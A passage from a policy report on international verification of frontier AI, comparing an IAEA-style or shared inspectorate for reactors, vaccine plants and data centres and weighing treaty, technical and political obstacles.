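A common body could also be a looser arrangement, such as a common set of rules or a shared service. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues suggested copying the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance. This would give AI oversight common rules without a new treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions neutral data centres, a shared service that rival states would build and guard together to run sensitive checks. The board also found that experts disagree widely on whether verification hardware built into chips could work between rival states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

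Krawec lists several writers who doubt that the IAEA is a good model for AI, including Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Ian Stewart. She says these rejections usually rest on general differences in the technology, enforcement or the role of states, without examining the IAEA's individual tools. She takes no position in her paper on whether to create a similar agency for AI.

In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) thinks the IAEA is a useful but limited model. He points out that the IAEA and the OPCW can report a violation but depend on governments and the Security Council to act on it. He cites the United States' withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and Russia's shielding of Syria in the Security Council. He concludes that an AI agreement would need the continuing support of the major powers, however good its inspectors were.

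Proposals for a body that covers several weapons are older and leave out AI. Trevor Findlay, in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, described a permanent UN body for all weapons of mass destruction, which would work with the IAEA and the OPCW and "not supplant" them. A 2007 article in World Politics Review argued for a small force of inspectors that could expand quickly when needed.

### Which objections come from the objects

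Some objections would remain even if every government wanted the common body to succeed. Inspectors still could not count cultures or copies of weights, and their findings would still be stronger for some buildings on the campus than for others.

The rules would also go out of date at different speeds. The IAEA's significant quantities date from 1977, while a limit on training computation may need revision within a year or two. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. A common body would need a similarly fast procedure for AI, but states would probably refuse to let anyone change nuclear limits that way.

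Other objections are based on the treaties. If the campus were in Japan, the reactor would be under comprehensive IAEA safeguards, but in the United States or India, inspectors could enter it only if the government had offered it for safeguards. No treaty in force gives inspectors a routine right to inspect the vaccine plant or the data centre in any of these countries. These limits on access would apply to three separate inspectorates as well as to each of the four kinds of common body.

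Negotiators can work around some gaps in membership, as they did for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Findlay suggested that a standing UN inspectorate could hire the treaty organisations to work in countries outside their treaties.

Restrictions on starting an investigation also come from the treaties. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) says that the organisation's staff cannot open an investigation, even when they hear credible allegations of chemical weapons use. Only member states can do so. Wasil notes that the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but that no official OPCW investigation of Russia's conduct followed. The chemicals were no harder to analyse than those in Syria.

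Political objections are the most immediate obstacle for AI. Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* reports that in September 2025 an American official, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that Washington "totally" rejected efforts by international organisations to assert centralised control of AI. The UN has since gone ahead with a scientific panel and a first global dialogue on AI, held in July 2026 (UNRIC, *From AI to 'killer robots'*), but neither is an inspectorate. Ansari adds that chip-importing states would resist any system that let chip-producing countries switch the chips off remotely, and he thinks better engineering alone cannot remove that objection. The IAEA has no power to switch off reactors remotely.

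Most of these political objections apply to any AI inspectorate, whether or not it also covers reactors and vaccine plants. The objection specific to a common body is that a state that quarrels with it over a reactor may also deny inspectors access to its vaccine plant and data centre. The IAEA lost access to Iraq along with UNSCOM in 1998, and if a common body had existed in 2025, Iran would probably have shut it out of every kind of site.

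A merged body could also withhold more from a government that expelled its inspectors, because it could offer help with reactors, vaccines and computing. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme gives its members access to nuclear technology, materials and training, and Krawec suggests studying an equivalent for AI. Losing such help would matter to countries that need it, but very little to the United States or China, which own most of the computing power that an AI agreement would have to cover.
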